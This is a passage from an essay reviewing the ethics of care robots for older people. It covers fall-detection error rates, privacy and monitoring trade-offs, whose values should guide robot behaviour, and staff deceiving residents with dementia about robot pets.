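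Misselhorn argues that a care robot needs some moral capacity because constant supervision would defeat its purpose. This is a sound objection to constant supervision, but van Wynsberghe's view doesn't require it. The wee-bot acts alone between two meetings with a nurse, and a medication robot could work alone until somebody refused a dose. The time saved would depend on how often a person had to step in and how much other work the robot created.

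### What happens in care homes

The 18 studies that Yuan and colleagues reviewed suggest that robots can create a lot of work. The studies describe 12 kinds of humanoid robot in residential aged care, mostly providing music, games, exercise or conversation. None of the robots could take responsibility for care independently. Carers had to type what Zora, a small humanoid, said in conversations, and group activities needed one carer to operate the robot and another to look after the residents. In another study, some carers compared their robot to an additional patient with dementia.

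Carers also had to be attentive to residents when the robots were not. When one resident told a robot he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong dose of medicine, the robot's reply dismissed his concern. In another study, a carer noticed that a robot's wrong answers were confusing residents, so she answered their questions herself and switched the robot to music, which cheered them up.

One resident appreciated a robot that greeted him by name every day, which he said nobody at the centre did in the same way. Carers who disliked leading exercises in public were glad to let a robot do it. But a robot that accompanied walking groups of people with dementia kept to a fixed route and speed, so carers could no longer adapt the walk to how residents felt that day. Carers who used the robot Pepper had to follow its standard activities instead of designing their own, and the researcher concluded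 that the robot deskilled them. Neither of these last two robots reasoned morally, so keeping moral reasoning out of a robot does not by itself protect carers' skills.

These findings support van Wynsberghe's claim that good care with robots depends on the people around them. They provide less evidence on whether a robot with a moral capacity would make care better or worse, because none of the robots had one. The review left out private homes and purely quantitative studies. Its search ended in March 2022, before today's language models, so newer robots may need less help with conversation.

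### A test of the design method

Yuan and colleagues note that few empirical studies of robots have applied care-centred value sensitive design. One reason may be that engineers find it hard to use. For a graduation thesis at Delft University of Technology, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) tried the approach at a commercial robotics company. The task was to develop navigation software that would make TIAGo, the type of robot used in the ALMI project, keep a suitable distance from people and respond to social cues.

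Landuyt first interviewed 19 robotics engineers and caregivers and found that the two groups gave different meanings to the same care values. A team could therefore agree that its robot should be attentive and still disagree about what to build. Landuyt's remedy was a hierarchy that translates each value into technical constraints. For instance, attentiveness might become a minimum distance from someone with a walking frame.

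The next problem was that van Wynsberghe's method skips the robot's technical development, when engineers choose the weights in the cost function, the formula the software uses to score possible paths. Giving more weight to speed may make the robot pass closer to people, while giving more weight to comfort may make it take longer to arrive. Landuyt calls these weights the "magic numbers" of ethics and adds a stage in which engineers record such trade-offs as ethical decisions. The robot does no moral reasoning, but it depends on numbers chosen by people, as Pontier and Hoorn's program does.

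Twenty care receivers, caregivers and managers compared the robot's behaviour in different scenarios, and they judged identical behaviour differently depending on the care setting. This counts against building in good values once, at the design stage. Either the robot must be configured separately for each site, or it must recognise what kind of place it is in.

The engineers involved said the new tools helped them organise what they already knew. This evidence is modest because it comes from one company and one robot function, passing someone in a corridor. Responding when someone refuses medicine is a much harder problem, and the gaps in the method would probably matter more there.

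### Autonomy with other people

Most of the designs discussed so far treat autonomy as something each person exercises alone. Walter's robot consults only Walter's ranking. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) criticises this individualistic view and recommends that designers adopt a relational one. On a relational view, people form and carry out their decisions with the help of others, so their autonomy depends partly on their relationships. A resident who refuses a tablet after talking to a nurse she trusts is better placed to decide than one who deals only with a robot. A robot that accepted every refusal could still reduce her autonomy if it replaced those conversations.

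Li also considers the autonomy of carers, whose professional judgment affects the quality of care. This applies to the walking groups, where the robot's fixed route limited the carers and, as a result, the residents.

Relatives could misuse the relational view to justify deciding for an older person, but the view does not have to lead to this, because relationships can help a competent person decide without giving anyone else the final say. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (Liedo, 2024) takes a relational approach to ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a home robot for older people who do not depend on others' care, and argues that such robots should never act paternalistically.

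### When nobody answers at night

Leaving moral choices to people requires somebody to be available, which is hardest to arrange at night. Only one of the 18 studies in Yuan and colleagues' review involved a robot that monitored residents' safety. The system made night work less tiring for carers, but the robot's flashing eyes frightened residents and disturbed their sleep.

Suppose Walter's robot finds him on the floor at three in the morning. He is awake but confused, and it isn't clear whether he wants help. The robot calls his daughter, then a neighbour, then a nursing service. If each has a 70 per cent chance of answering, independently of the others, all three calls fail 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 users who each have one such emergency a year, about 27 would get no answer. The true figure could be higher, since people tend to be asleep at the same time.

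The wee-bot can wait if no nurse comes, because a late urine sample does little harm. But if Walter's robot waits, he stays on the floor. Ben Byford, another of Poulsen's co-authors, warns that a robot with only safety features may do nothing in a situation its code does not cover. Formosa and Ryan want a moral machine for cases like Walter's, where the robot cannot pass the decision to a person.

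Van Wynsberghe's view can still cover cases where nobody responds, because people, including Walter, can decide beforehand what the robot should do. The robot might call an ambulance after ten minutes, for example. But ten minutes is too long if he is bleeding, and an ambulance may be unnecessary if he has only slid out of his chair. As people add these distinctions, the fallback becomes a set of rules like the York group's, and it can have the same kinds of gaps.

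The other option is to use such robots only where somebody is on duty all night, in line with van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice to limit complex robots to certain settings. This may be the best policy in a nursing home, but it would exclude Walter, who has a robot because he lives alone.

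## Can a robot recognise a situation that calls for moral judgment?

Every plan for Walter's fall, from ringing his daughter to calling an ambulance after ten minutes, starts when the robot finds him on the floor. The other designs depend on recognition too. The Andersons' robot scores its actions from a list of perceptions. A SLEEC rule applies only once its "when" event occurs. The Dublin governor uses a description of the present case to find similar ones, and a language model acts on its interpretation of the scene. Even if a nurse makes the decision, as van Wynsberghe would prefer, the robot must recognise that someone has refused a tablet.

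Recognition can fail in three ways. A sensor may be wrong, for example if the tray registers a tablet as taken when it has rolled under the bed. A rule may be vague, for example if it exempts a resident who is "busy" but doesn't specify whether half listening to the radio counts. Or the robot's software may have no way to represent a relevant fact, such as that the resident is fasting before an operation. Better sensors would help with the first problem but not the third.

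### The frame problem

Unrepresented facts are an old problem. In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which began as a technical difficulty for programs that reason by logic. Programmers can state what changes when a robot moves a glass, but in classical logic it doesn't follow that everything else stays the same, for instance that the curtains are still closed. According to Misselhorn, researchers have largely solved this technical problem, but a wider philosophical one remains. Any new information might bear on anything else, so it is hard to see how general rules could pick out in advance what is relevant.

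The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons applied the frame problem to ethics in 2009. According to Misselhorn, they hold that general principles without exceptions can capture part of morality but not all of it. She therefore thinks the frame problem does not rule out top-down designs.

A robot that only manages medicines may still need more than part of morality. Its narrow job limits its actions, perhaps to reminding, recording and reporting, but not the facts that bear on which one to choose. A resident may refuse a tablet because her doctor changed the dose by telephone, because this month's tablets look different, or because her husband died that morning and she wants to be left alone. Principles can cover the common cases. In unusual ones the robot could call a person, but it first has to notice that the situation is unusual, and a sensor in the tray gives the same reading whether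 a patient is fasting or has forgotten her tablet.

### Falls and false alarms

Researchers have measured fall detection in some detail, and the results depend heavily on whether the falls are real. *A new design of a fall detection system integrating landmark identification* (2026) reports that a camera system detected 19 of 20 falls (95 per cent) staged at the author's home.

For *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) installed depth cameras in a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. Two researchers reviewed 6,272 hours of recordings and counted 74 falls by six residents. The software had detected 39 of them, while staff had recorded only 21. After an update, the software detected 23 of 34 falls, though in different residents, so the update may not explain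 the improvement. More than half of its alerts were false.

Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, tested fall-detection programs on recordings of real falls from sensors worn on the lower back. Lowering the best program's threshold caught more falls but raised many more false alarms. They chose thresholds with a formula that adds the number of false alarms to c times the number of missed falls, where c is how many times worse a missed fall is judged to be than a false alarm. Raising c from 1 to 10 increased the share of falls detected from 78 to 89 per cent, and false alarms from 0.48 to 1.68 an hour. Setting c is already a moral choice, and whoever chooses the threshold makes it before Ruth's or Walter's values enter any decision model. Ruth, who ranks health first, would presumably want a higher c than Walter.

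Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested their own company's prototype, which uses the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash to check short thermal-camera clips for falls. They compared it with two conventional detectors that had caught at least 94 per cent of falls in a laboratory. The table also includes a wearable-sensor system for people with multiple sclerosis, described in *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*. The table gives all false alarms as weekly rates.

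| System | Falls | Detected | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth cameras (Kamo and colleagues) | 74 real | 53% | About 1.3 per room |
| Sensor on the back, standard threshold (Aderinola and colleagues) | 124 real | 75% | About 59 |
| The same, low threshold | 124 real | 94% | About 570 |
| Wearable sensors at home (*Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*) | Real | 92% | About 4.6 |
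| Thermal camera and language model (Junca and Junca) | 9 staged | 4 of 9 | None in 76 hours |
| Thermal camera and conventional detectors | 9 staged | 6 and 7 of 9 | About 100 and 170 |

The rates for the sensor on the back come from 20-minute recordings with one fall each, so they may not hold for a whole week. The language model's 76 hours without a false alarm are also too few to rule out one a day.

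Much of the language model's caution came from a sentence in its prompt saying that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Without that sentence, it caught all nine falls, but it also reported a fall both times someone lay down on purpose. A robot that enters a room after a fall also has to recognise a person who is already on the floor. The original prompt covered only an upright person collapsing, and with it the model reported none of the 22 clips that began with someone on the floor after a fall.

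Percentages can make false alarms look rarer than they are. *TaFall* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.00126 per cent for a thermal sensor that ran for 27 days in four rooms of two care facilities. The system processes 20 readings a second. If the rate is per reading, there could be about 20 false readings a day for a person who is always in view, though several might belong to one alarm. One false alarm occurred because a backpack blocked the heat from someone's torso.

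Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when falls are rare. Suppose a resident falls twice a year, and her robot detects 95 per cent of falls and raises one false alarm a week. These numbers are invented, and no system in the table has shown that it does so well. In a year the robot raises 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alarms and 52 false ones, so only 1.9 ÷ 53.9 = 3.5 per cent of its alarms are real. In general, if s is the share of falls detected, f the number of falls a year and a the number of false alarms a year, the share of alarms that are real is

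sf ÷ (sf + a).

Detecting every fall would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 3.7 per cent. To make half the alarms real, the robot would have to cut its false alarms to about two a year. Nearly half of the alerts in the Japanese facility were real because its residents fell so often, about twice a week each on average.

ALMI's rule, for example, requires the robot to call emergency support when the user is on the floor. With these numbers, the robot would call about 54 times a year, and 52 of those calls would be mistakes. Whoever answered would probably stop hurrying, which would make the real calls less useful.

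It is better for the robot to check with the resident before calling for help. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that responds to signs of a fall with a 60-second check, which the user can end by saying "okay" or pressing a button. If the resident in the example answered nine out of ten false alarms, her robot would make about five needless calls a year, and roughly a quarter of its calls would be real. This assumes that she never says she is fine when she has fallen.

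The check works least well when people are asleep. Dozing in a chair or lying on a sofa can trigger it, and if the sleeper doesn't answer, the robot enters emergency mode. Under ALMI's repaired rule, the robot calls for help when someone on the floor doesn't respond, so it would make the same error if it mistook the sofa for the floor.

### Distress, confusion and assent

A robot may also need to recognise what a resident feels. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five programs for reading facial expressions on 2,052 posed photographs. The programs were 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also less accurate on older faces, but by only 9 points. The two programs trained on a dataset called AffectNet classified older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62 per cent of the time. A robot using either program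 might wrongly detect distress in most residents who were just sitting still.

Misselhorn suggests that emotion-recognition software might one day interpret a user's reactions to the training scenarios. With errors like these, the software could mistake Walter's resting face for disapproval. The problem may be fairly easy to reduce, since retraining only the last layer of each program on older faces shrank the gap to about 4 points or less. But spontaneous expressions may be harder to recognise than posed ones.

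Home sensors can pick up agitation in people with dementia, but only roughly. *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* (Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that used data on movement, sleep, light and temperature from the homes of 63 people. It correctly identified 71 per cent of eight-day periods with agitation and 75 per cent of those without it. The result might help a doctor review someone's treatment, but a robot couldn't use it to tell whether the person is upset now. The review *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* cites a study whose program used the previous 30 minutes of data and was 98.6 per cent accurate, but that study had only one participant, according to Bafaloukou and colleagues.

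The interviews on night-time disorientation show what people want from a robot, but not how reliably it could detect confusion. Mistakes could do harm. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* reports that people with dementia can find it confrontational when someone corrects them. A robot's correction may be easier to accept, but probably not for a resident who wasn't confused and only got up for a glass of water.

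There seem to be few measurements of how well robots recognise assent. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that in cluttered rooms a robot accept a gesture only after the person has held it for about a second, and confirm it in words where needed. This would prevent some errors, but a resident who is tired of being asked may say "all right, then" without really agreeing.

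### When to open the curtains

Perfect sensors would still leave the problem of vague conditions. Townsend and colleagues' rule about opening the curtains on request already had an exception for an undressed user, and later work adds another for a user who is highly distressed. Assadi and Inverardi rewrite the rule without "unless":

- if the user is dressed, open the curtains;
- otherwise, if she is not highly distressed, keep them closed;
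- otherwise, open them.

People disagree about whether a nightgown counts as being dressed. Assadi and Inverardi therefore use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Each user scores how much each type of clothing contributes to being dressed and sets the total at which she counts as dressed. In their example, the threshold is 0.8, and a dress scores 1, nightwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a top 0.4, and socks or a hat 0.1. A user in a top and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while a user in a top and socks scores 0.5 and does not.

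The procedure ignores repeated scores so that a second pair of socks adds nothing. As a side effect, a user who had scored tops and trousers at 0.5 each would count as undressed even when wearing both.

The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. A reading can be partly "medium" and partly "high". Each combination of categories has a rule that assigns it low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. The weight w of a rule is the degree to which its worst-fitting condition is true, and the robot calculates the weighted average

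D = (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Suppose a rule for high distress has weight 0.6 and a rule for medium distress has weight 0.4. Then D = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, D would be 0.59 and the robot would keep the curtains closed.

This method lets several uncertain signs count together, and it makes the thresholds explicit, so people can discuss and change them. But it still needs a cutoff, because the robot must either open the curtains or not. It also doesn't establish that the readings measure distress. A fever could make a calm resident seem distressed, and the robot would then open the curtains and expose her to the street. A frightened resident whose heart medicine slows her pulse might seem calm. Assadi and Inverardi work through the example but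 do not test it with people. The robot could instead ask, "You're not dressed. Shall I open them anyway?", since the resident has just spoken to it.

### Noticing what nobody listed

The curtain rule takes clothing into account because somebody thought to include it, but it does not cover a roommate who has a migraine and needs the dark. Some philosophers regard noticing such things as central to morality. Misselhorn describes views that compare moral capacity to perception because it consists in attending to the features that matter in a situation. If these views are right, people who give a robot a ready-made list of features have already done much of the moral work for it.

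Most of the tests described so far did not measure whether a robot can recognise a situation that calls for moral judgment, because they supplied the relevant facts or told the system what to look for. Zhu and colleagues' runs without safety checks come closer, since the danger was incidental to an ordinary task such as serving food. But these tasks involved physical harm rather than privacy, dignity or a person's wishes.

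A fuller test could send a robot on an errand, such as bringing tea, and put an unrelated problem in the room. For example, a letter with a diagnosis might lie open in front of a visitor, or a resident might be in tears. Researchers would record whether the robot did anything differently or told anyone, without having asked it to look for problems. Some rooms should contain no problem, because a robot that raised frequent false alarms would be of little use.

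### The cost of watching more closely

A robot usually has to watch people more closely to recognise more situations. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, faced this problem when they designed Dori, a Korean robot that looks like a teddy bear. It offers games and conversation, dispenses medicines and monitors its user. Records of meals, sleep, bowel movements and falls would help in caring for frail people with memory problems, but Dori needs a camera to collect them. The team asked 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff about two cases.

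In one, Mr A has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so that the robot can monitor him, but doesn't want it to do so while he undresses. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Care workers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Does observation by the robot impair dignity (1) or serve treatment (7)? | 6.05 | 4.88 |
| Does filming impair dignity (1) or leave it intact (7)? | 5.23 | 3.96 |
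| Should older people or their guardians be able to change the privacy settings? (7 = yes) | 4.86 | 5.08 |
| If the person asks the robot to stop filming, should it continue (1) or stop at once (7)? | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Which matters more, dignity and privacy (1) or detecting falls (7)? | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| Is telling the family about bowel movements a serious breach of privacy (1) or no breach (7)? | 5.82 | 4.72 |

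Care workers accepted more monitoring than medical staff did, and the two groups differed most on whether to stop filming on request. The question about filming and dignity was somewhat leading because it opened with a reminder that the robot is not a person.

In the other case, Mr K ignores reminders to take a lunchtime medicine that makes him very sleepy. Both groups opposed stopping the reminders at the first refusal (3.09 and 3.20 out of 7) and leaned towards stopping after about three (4.82 and 4.80). Dori therefore reminds him three times, then stops and sends a record to family and medical staff.

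Kim and colleagues based Dori's ethical settings on the care workers' answers, because the robot takes over part of their role. If a user tells Dori to turn off the camera, it explains why it is watching and asks again. It normally stops after a second "no", but during certain tasks for the caregiver it asks up to three times. Kim and colleagues did not survey any older people, and assumed that older people share their families' goals. That is a serious omission in a study about dignity, since someone in Mr A's position might well have disagreed with both groups.

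As a compromise, Dori's software reduces each camera image to the positions of the body's joints, so the robot can record events such as falls without storing pictures. To show that it could recognise a fall, Kim and colleagues tracked joint angles during one sudden falling movement and found a pattern clearly different from that of sitting down. They did not measure how often the robot's fall detection would be correct.

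If the robot stores no pictures, a data leak could reveal less, although a log of Mr A's bowel movements is still private. Using only joint positions also limits what the robot can recognise. It can detect that a resident is standing at the window, but not that she is undressed.

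## Whose values should count, and do people agree?

Dori's designers took its values from care workers. The Andersons rely on ethicists, Misselhorn on the person receiving care, and the York group on a mixed group of stakeholders. In the Dublin design, a practitioner and the care home share the choice. A manufacturer can also decide by itself or ask the public.

Each of these groups has some claim. The person receiving care has to live with the result, while relatives and staff do work that the robot can make easier or harder. Ethicists have thought longer about such conflicts, and the manufacturer is accountable for the product. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 248 publications and lists whose interests should come first among the questions that the literature has not settled. The choice matters more because these people do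 not all want the same thing.

### What people said when researchers asked them

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report on 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Some groups consisted of older people, some of relatives and friends who look after someone, and some of paid carers. They discussed four stories about a robot in an older person's home:

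- Marie has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's suggestions to get up and walk.
- Frank has only one friend to talk to about fishing, and his daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online forum.
- Nina is often rude, so her robot withholds help until she says please.
- Louis falls about once a week and plays online poker through the robot. He doesn't want it to alert his daughters-in-law every time he falls.

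All three kinds of group tended to put autonomy above the other values, except when someone could come to serious harm. Most participants thought that Louis's robot should call for help if he couldn't get up, even if he didn't want it to. They thought he should be able to choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited, but not to turn the alert off. They disagreed about how long the wait should be.

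The groups also differed in how far they would give way. Older people looked for a compromise and felt that the older person's wishes should prevail if they couldn't find one. Relatives relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers preferred to negotiate and conceded less. One carer would tell Louis that fall alerts were "the bare minimum" for supporting him at home.

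Draper and Sorell had already argued, on philosophical grounds, for six values with autonomy ranked first. They didn't tell the participants about this ranking and looked for evidence against it, so the support they found counts as evidence for it. But they wrote the stories to bring out those six values, so the study is weak evidence that no other values matter.

A smaller study found many more values, 22 in all. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked people at a Swiss nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and take them there. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they first answered open questions about each of the robot's six tasks, then chose the three most important values for each task from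 a set of 14 cards. Zhong and Schmiedel also held two focus groups. Eight of the 22 values were not on the cards, including efficiency, collaboration and humour.

Competence came up most often, followed by individuality (meeting each resident's own needs and preferences), trust and safety. Autonomy came up less often than safety, but people did not necessarily rank it lower, since it was relevant mainly when a resident refused to go to therapy. In that case, every group said the resident's decision should stand, though all the groups except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person first.

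An online survey in the United States measured how many people would accept a particular rule in the medication dilemma, which neither earlier study was designed to do. It used answers from 223 people with a median age of 34. In the dilemma, a patient called Annie refuses a medicine, and without it she will develop one of eight conditions, from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, respondents marked which of 12 robot actions were permissible. Six concerned her privacy, such as texting her doctor, and six concerned her autonomy, from accepting her decision to holding her down and giving her the medicine.

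For about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than three quarters of respondents gave the same answer. They agreed that the robot may ask again and must never restrain her. For the three most severe conditions, they also agreed that it may record the refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts. For the milder conditions, they disagreed about these small intrusions on her privacy. That disagreement is awkward because it covers the missed painkiller, on which the Dublin robots also differed.

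The agreement on asking again is also of limited use. Respondents did not consider a repeated request a violation of autonomy, but the Dublin robot's designers did, and the survey did not cover a fifth or tenth reminder.

If three quarters of respondents agree on a rule, up to a quarter would still object to it. Few respondents worked in health care, and most were decades younger than the people who would live with such a robot. The scenario does not specify whether Annie understands her decision. The three most severe conditions were Parkinson's disease, depression and schizophrenia, so some respondents may have allowed more intrusion because they doubted her judgment rather than because the illness was worse.

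### One word, several rules

People who agree that a value matters may still want different things from the robot. Landuyt found this among engineers and caregivers in Delft, and it also happens among people in the same care home.

| Value | One view | Another view | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Residents: let me make my own decisions | Two relatives: be polite, but show some authority | Zhong and Schmiedel |
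| Trust | A resident: keep what I tell you confidential | Caregivers: yes, but tell us about residents' physical and mental condition | Zhong and Schmiedel |
| Privacy | A resident: knock, then come in | Another resident: don't come in without permission | Zhong and Schmiedel |
| Individuality | Residents: use my hobbies and past jobs to make conversation | Relatives: don't use information about the family | Zhong and Schmiedel |
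| Autonomy | Older people: my wishes prevail if we can't find a compromise | Paid carers: there are some conditions you must accept | Draper and Sorell |

If designers recorded only that everyone in the home valued trust, they wouldn't know whether the robot should keep a resident's low mood private or report it to the nurses. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should ask for the resident's consent before sharing such information. They also propose that it notify staff when a resident refuses therapy or decides to walk back alone, but they don't mention consent in those cases, even though a resident might well regard both kinds of report as informing on her.

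Even the popular idea of persuasion covers very different behaviour. In Frank's case, one participant in Draper and Sorell's study suggested letting him try the forum before he rejected it. Another suggested that his daughter could show him the forum and pretend she had pressed the wrong button.

### What each method can find out

Some of these differences come from how researchers ask. Each method of value elicitation is good at some things and poor at others.

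| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | A person's reasons, and values that nobody had listed | How many others agree, and anything the person would rather not tell an interviewer |
| Focus group | How people argue, and what they would give up | The views of people who stay quiet in front of others |
| Scenario survey | How many people accept an action, and how one changed fact affects this | Their reasons, and options that were not on the list |
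| Rule-writing workshop | Whether a group can turn its values into a rule with exceptions | The views of people who were not invited |
| Training dialogue | How one user chooses between values in particular situations | How strongly the user feels, and whether the choice would be the same in real life |

The Swiss study illustrates two of these problems. A member of the care staff sat in on the residents' focus group, which may have made it harder for residents to complain about how staff treat them. At least one interviewee chose each card, which Zhong and Schmiedel take as a sign that the list was valid. But each interviewee could make up to 18 choices, so an unused card would have been surprising.

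All five methods record what people say, which may differ from what they want when a robot is in the room. In a survey of 27 European countries, more than half of respondents wanted to ban robots from care, yet people who have used care robots are generally positive about them. Someone could also like the idea of reminders but find them unbearable when they are repeated. Differences between groups remain even after people meet a robot. *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* surveyed people who had interacted with a robot and found that older participants gave higher ratings than caregivers did to having control over it and being able to switch it off.

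Researchers could watch what people do instead, but behaviour is ambiguous. A resident who obeys the robot may agree with it or may just want it to be quiet.

People's views also depend on whose situation they are judging, as Misselhorn's reviewer suspected. In *Are we ready for robots that care for us?*, about 28 per cent of the healthy older adults were interested in robotic companionship. They thought it could help people who were isolated or depressed, but saw no benefit for themselves. Carers in Draper and Sorell's study tended to expect older people to be stubborn and to have trouble accepting a robot. The older participants did not always match this expectation. They took the robot's presence for granted and discussed what it should and shouldn't do.

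The American survey's questions were about Annie, so the answers can't show what respondents would want for themselves. It would be better to ask half the respondents about Annie and half about a case in which they themselves refuse. Misselhorn warns that people who have had little may ask for too little, so people's answers about themselves also need careful interpretation.

### People with dementia

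Dementia makes these problems harder, because a person may no longer be able to compare the options or remember having chosen one. Designers can then turn to the person's earlier wishes, their current reactions, or a proxy who decides on their behalf. Leineweber and colleagues say it is also unsettled who should decide for people with cognitive impairments, and how.

*Robot Dilemmas*, by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues, summarises an argument by Jongsma and Schweda for judging lies to people with dementia by those people's earlier wishes. Because dementia gets worse and doesn't reverse, Jongsma and Schweda think we should ask what the person would have chosen when still able to make such decisions, rather than whether the person might find out about the lie later.

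Advance instructions give the person a say that nobody else can provide, but few people leave any about robots. They may also be wrong about what they will want later. A man who would have found a robot cat insulting at seventy may happily stroke one for hours at eighty-five, and it isn't obvious that his earlier view should justify taking it away.

Present assent deals with that case, because he plainly likes the cat. It works less well when the person can't see the consequences. He can show that he enjoys talking to a robot without understanding that it sends recordings to his family. Assent also has to be voluntary. In *What helps, what hinders?*, focus groups on using a robot in group therapy for people with dementia discussed how to ensure that participation was voluntary and how to respond respectfully to someone who refused the robot.

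A relative who acts as a proxy may know the person's history better than anyone, but relatives have their own interests. The Swiss relatives wanted to keep family information from the robot partly to protect themselves. Participants in Draper and Sorell's groups thought relatives had no right to interfere with an older person's way of life just because it cost money they might have inherited. Carers could also easily misjudge how older people who can't speak for themselves feel about robots, if they misjudge the feelings of those who can.

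It seems best to combine the three sources. Staff could ask the relative what the person used to want, rather than what the relative wants now, and use the answer to decide what to offer. Whether to continue would then depend on the person's reaction. This would work for a robot cat or a conversation, where stopping does no harm, but not for responding to a fall.

### Robot cats and the truth

Robot cats and dogs in Swedish nursing homes show how far daily practice can differ from official values. They move and meow or bark, and many residents with dementia take them for real animals. Swedish guidance is strict about being truthful about what a robot is. Redmalm and colleagues carried out 93 interviews at 13 nursing homes between 2022 and 2024, mainly with nursing assistants, and observed daily work at eight homes.

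Only a few care workers said they always explained that the animal was a robot. One of them, who coordinated new technology, insisted on telling residents at the start, though she admitted that she also petted the cat and called it beautiful as if it were alive. Residents often forgot the explanation, so staff had to repeat it. An assistant nurse called repeated explanations cruel and compared them to sitting in a cinema next to someone who keeps explaining the special effects.

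Most staff preferred to play along when residents treated robot pets as real animals. When one woman's robot dog got dirty or broke, staff swapped it for an identical one without telling her. Others gently tossed a robot cat into a resident's lap so that it seemed to be seeking company, or made up a life story for it. Turning the robot off did not end the deception, as one resident praised her switched-off cat for being so calm and kept food and water for it in her room.

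Staff usually justified this by the residents' well-being, which is a serious reason. But several also agreed that lying is a quick way to comfort someone when staff are busy, so their own interests were involved too. Deception can also hurt residents, who may still mind being tricked whatever else they have forgotten. In one story a nurse had heard from a colleague, a resident noticed that a cat's ears felt like plastic, realised what it was and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?"

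Official policy is different in the UK, where the Newcastle model accepts lies in select cases, if staff use them cautiously and only in the person's interest. A designer who followed the Swedish guidance would build a talking robot that explains what it is each time a resident forgets, whereas training the robot on what staff do would produce one that lies. The study can't show which is better for residents, because the interviews were with staff. Clinics could ask people soon after a diagnosis whether they would want a robot animal later, and whether they would want anyone to correct them about what it is.

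### How values enter a product

Intuition Robotics, the maker of ElliQ, chose truthfulness. Berlinger and six co-authors analysed the company's ethical documents in a 2026 preprint from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. Two co-authors work for the company, one as its chief executive, so this is partly an inside account.

The founder of the company that makes ElliQ drafted principles for it in 2016, before there was a product, and the team revised them as practical questions came up. One question was whether a relative who had paid for the robot should have a claim to the data it collected. The team decided that ElliQ would share data only with the user's explicit permission. By 2026 the company had a public code with six principles, the newest of which concerns the user's well-being.

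A principle such as honesty is too general for an engineer to work out what the robot should say, so the company also wrote an internal guide to ElliQ's persona and character. The guide describes what the robot would never say or do, even if a user asked. For example, when a user starts treating ElliQ as human, it reminds them that it is a robot. The company also decided to limit how many conversations ElliQ starts each day and to keep it from mentioning medicines when the user has a guest.

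ElliQ's maker gives different people a say over the robot's goals depending on the task. If a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ presents it to the user and promotes it only if the user agrees. If the user has connected ElliQ to healthcare professionals, those professionals set some goals directly, including medication instructions.

The code is vaguer about the medication dilemma. It commits the robot to always acting in the user's best interest, but also to letting the user's wishes govern its suggestions "when possible". It doesn't say what the robot should do when the two conflict. The internal guide may, but the company has not published it, so users can't look up how the robot would respond if they refused a tablet.

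Berlinger's analysis covers what the company wrote and doesn't test whether ElliQ behaves accordingly. It does show how informally such values can arise. The team asked itself, "What kind of AI would we trust to live alongside our own parents?" This question takes a relative's point of view, and the evidence above suggests that relatives and older people would sometimes answer it differently. Pilots with older users could have corrected for this, but the analysis doesn't report which principles changed because a user objected.

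### What agreement would establish

When people agree on a rule, they may be relying on beliefs about what robots achieve. A family may accept constant monitoring because they think it will keep their mother safe, or a companion robot because they think it will make her less lonely. If the monitoring doesn't prevent harm, the family's agreement is no longer a reason to use it. In their review, Leineweber and colleagues warn that much of the debate consists of "speculative hope and fear", and that many claims about effects such as quality of life lack sufficient evidence. Their search ended in March 2023 and they did not grade the quality of the publications, so the review doesn't show which claims are sound.

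There is also little research on how common ethicists' concerns, such as deception and infantilisation, are among the people affected, as Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*. Their own survey was of younger adults. They suggest that a gap between the views of ethicists and those of the people affected might itself be ethically relevant. If residents don't mind something that ethicists condemn, the ethicists may be wrong, or the residents may not have been told what the robot does with their data.

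Agreement is still a good reason to use a rule. People are more likely to understand a rule they have accepted and less likely to work around it, and if they have discussed it properly, somebody has probably raised the obvious objections. Agreement counts for more when it comes from the people who will bear the consequences, whereas the care workers in Kim and colleagues' study were agreeing about somebody else's bathroom.

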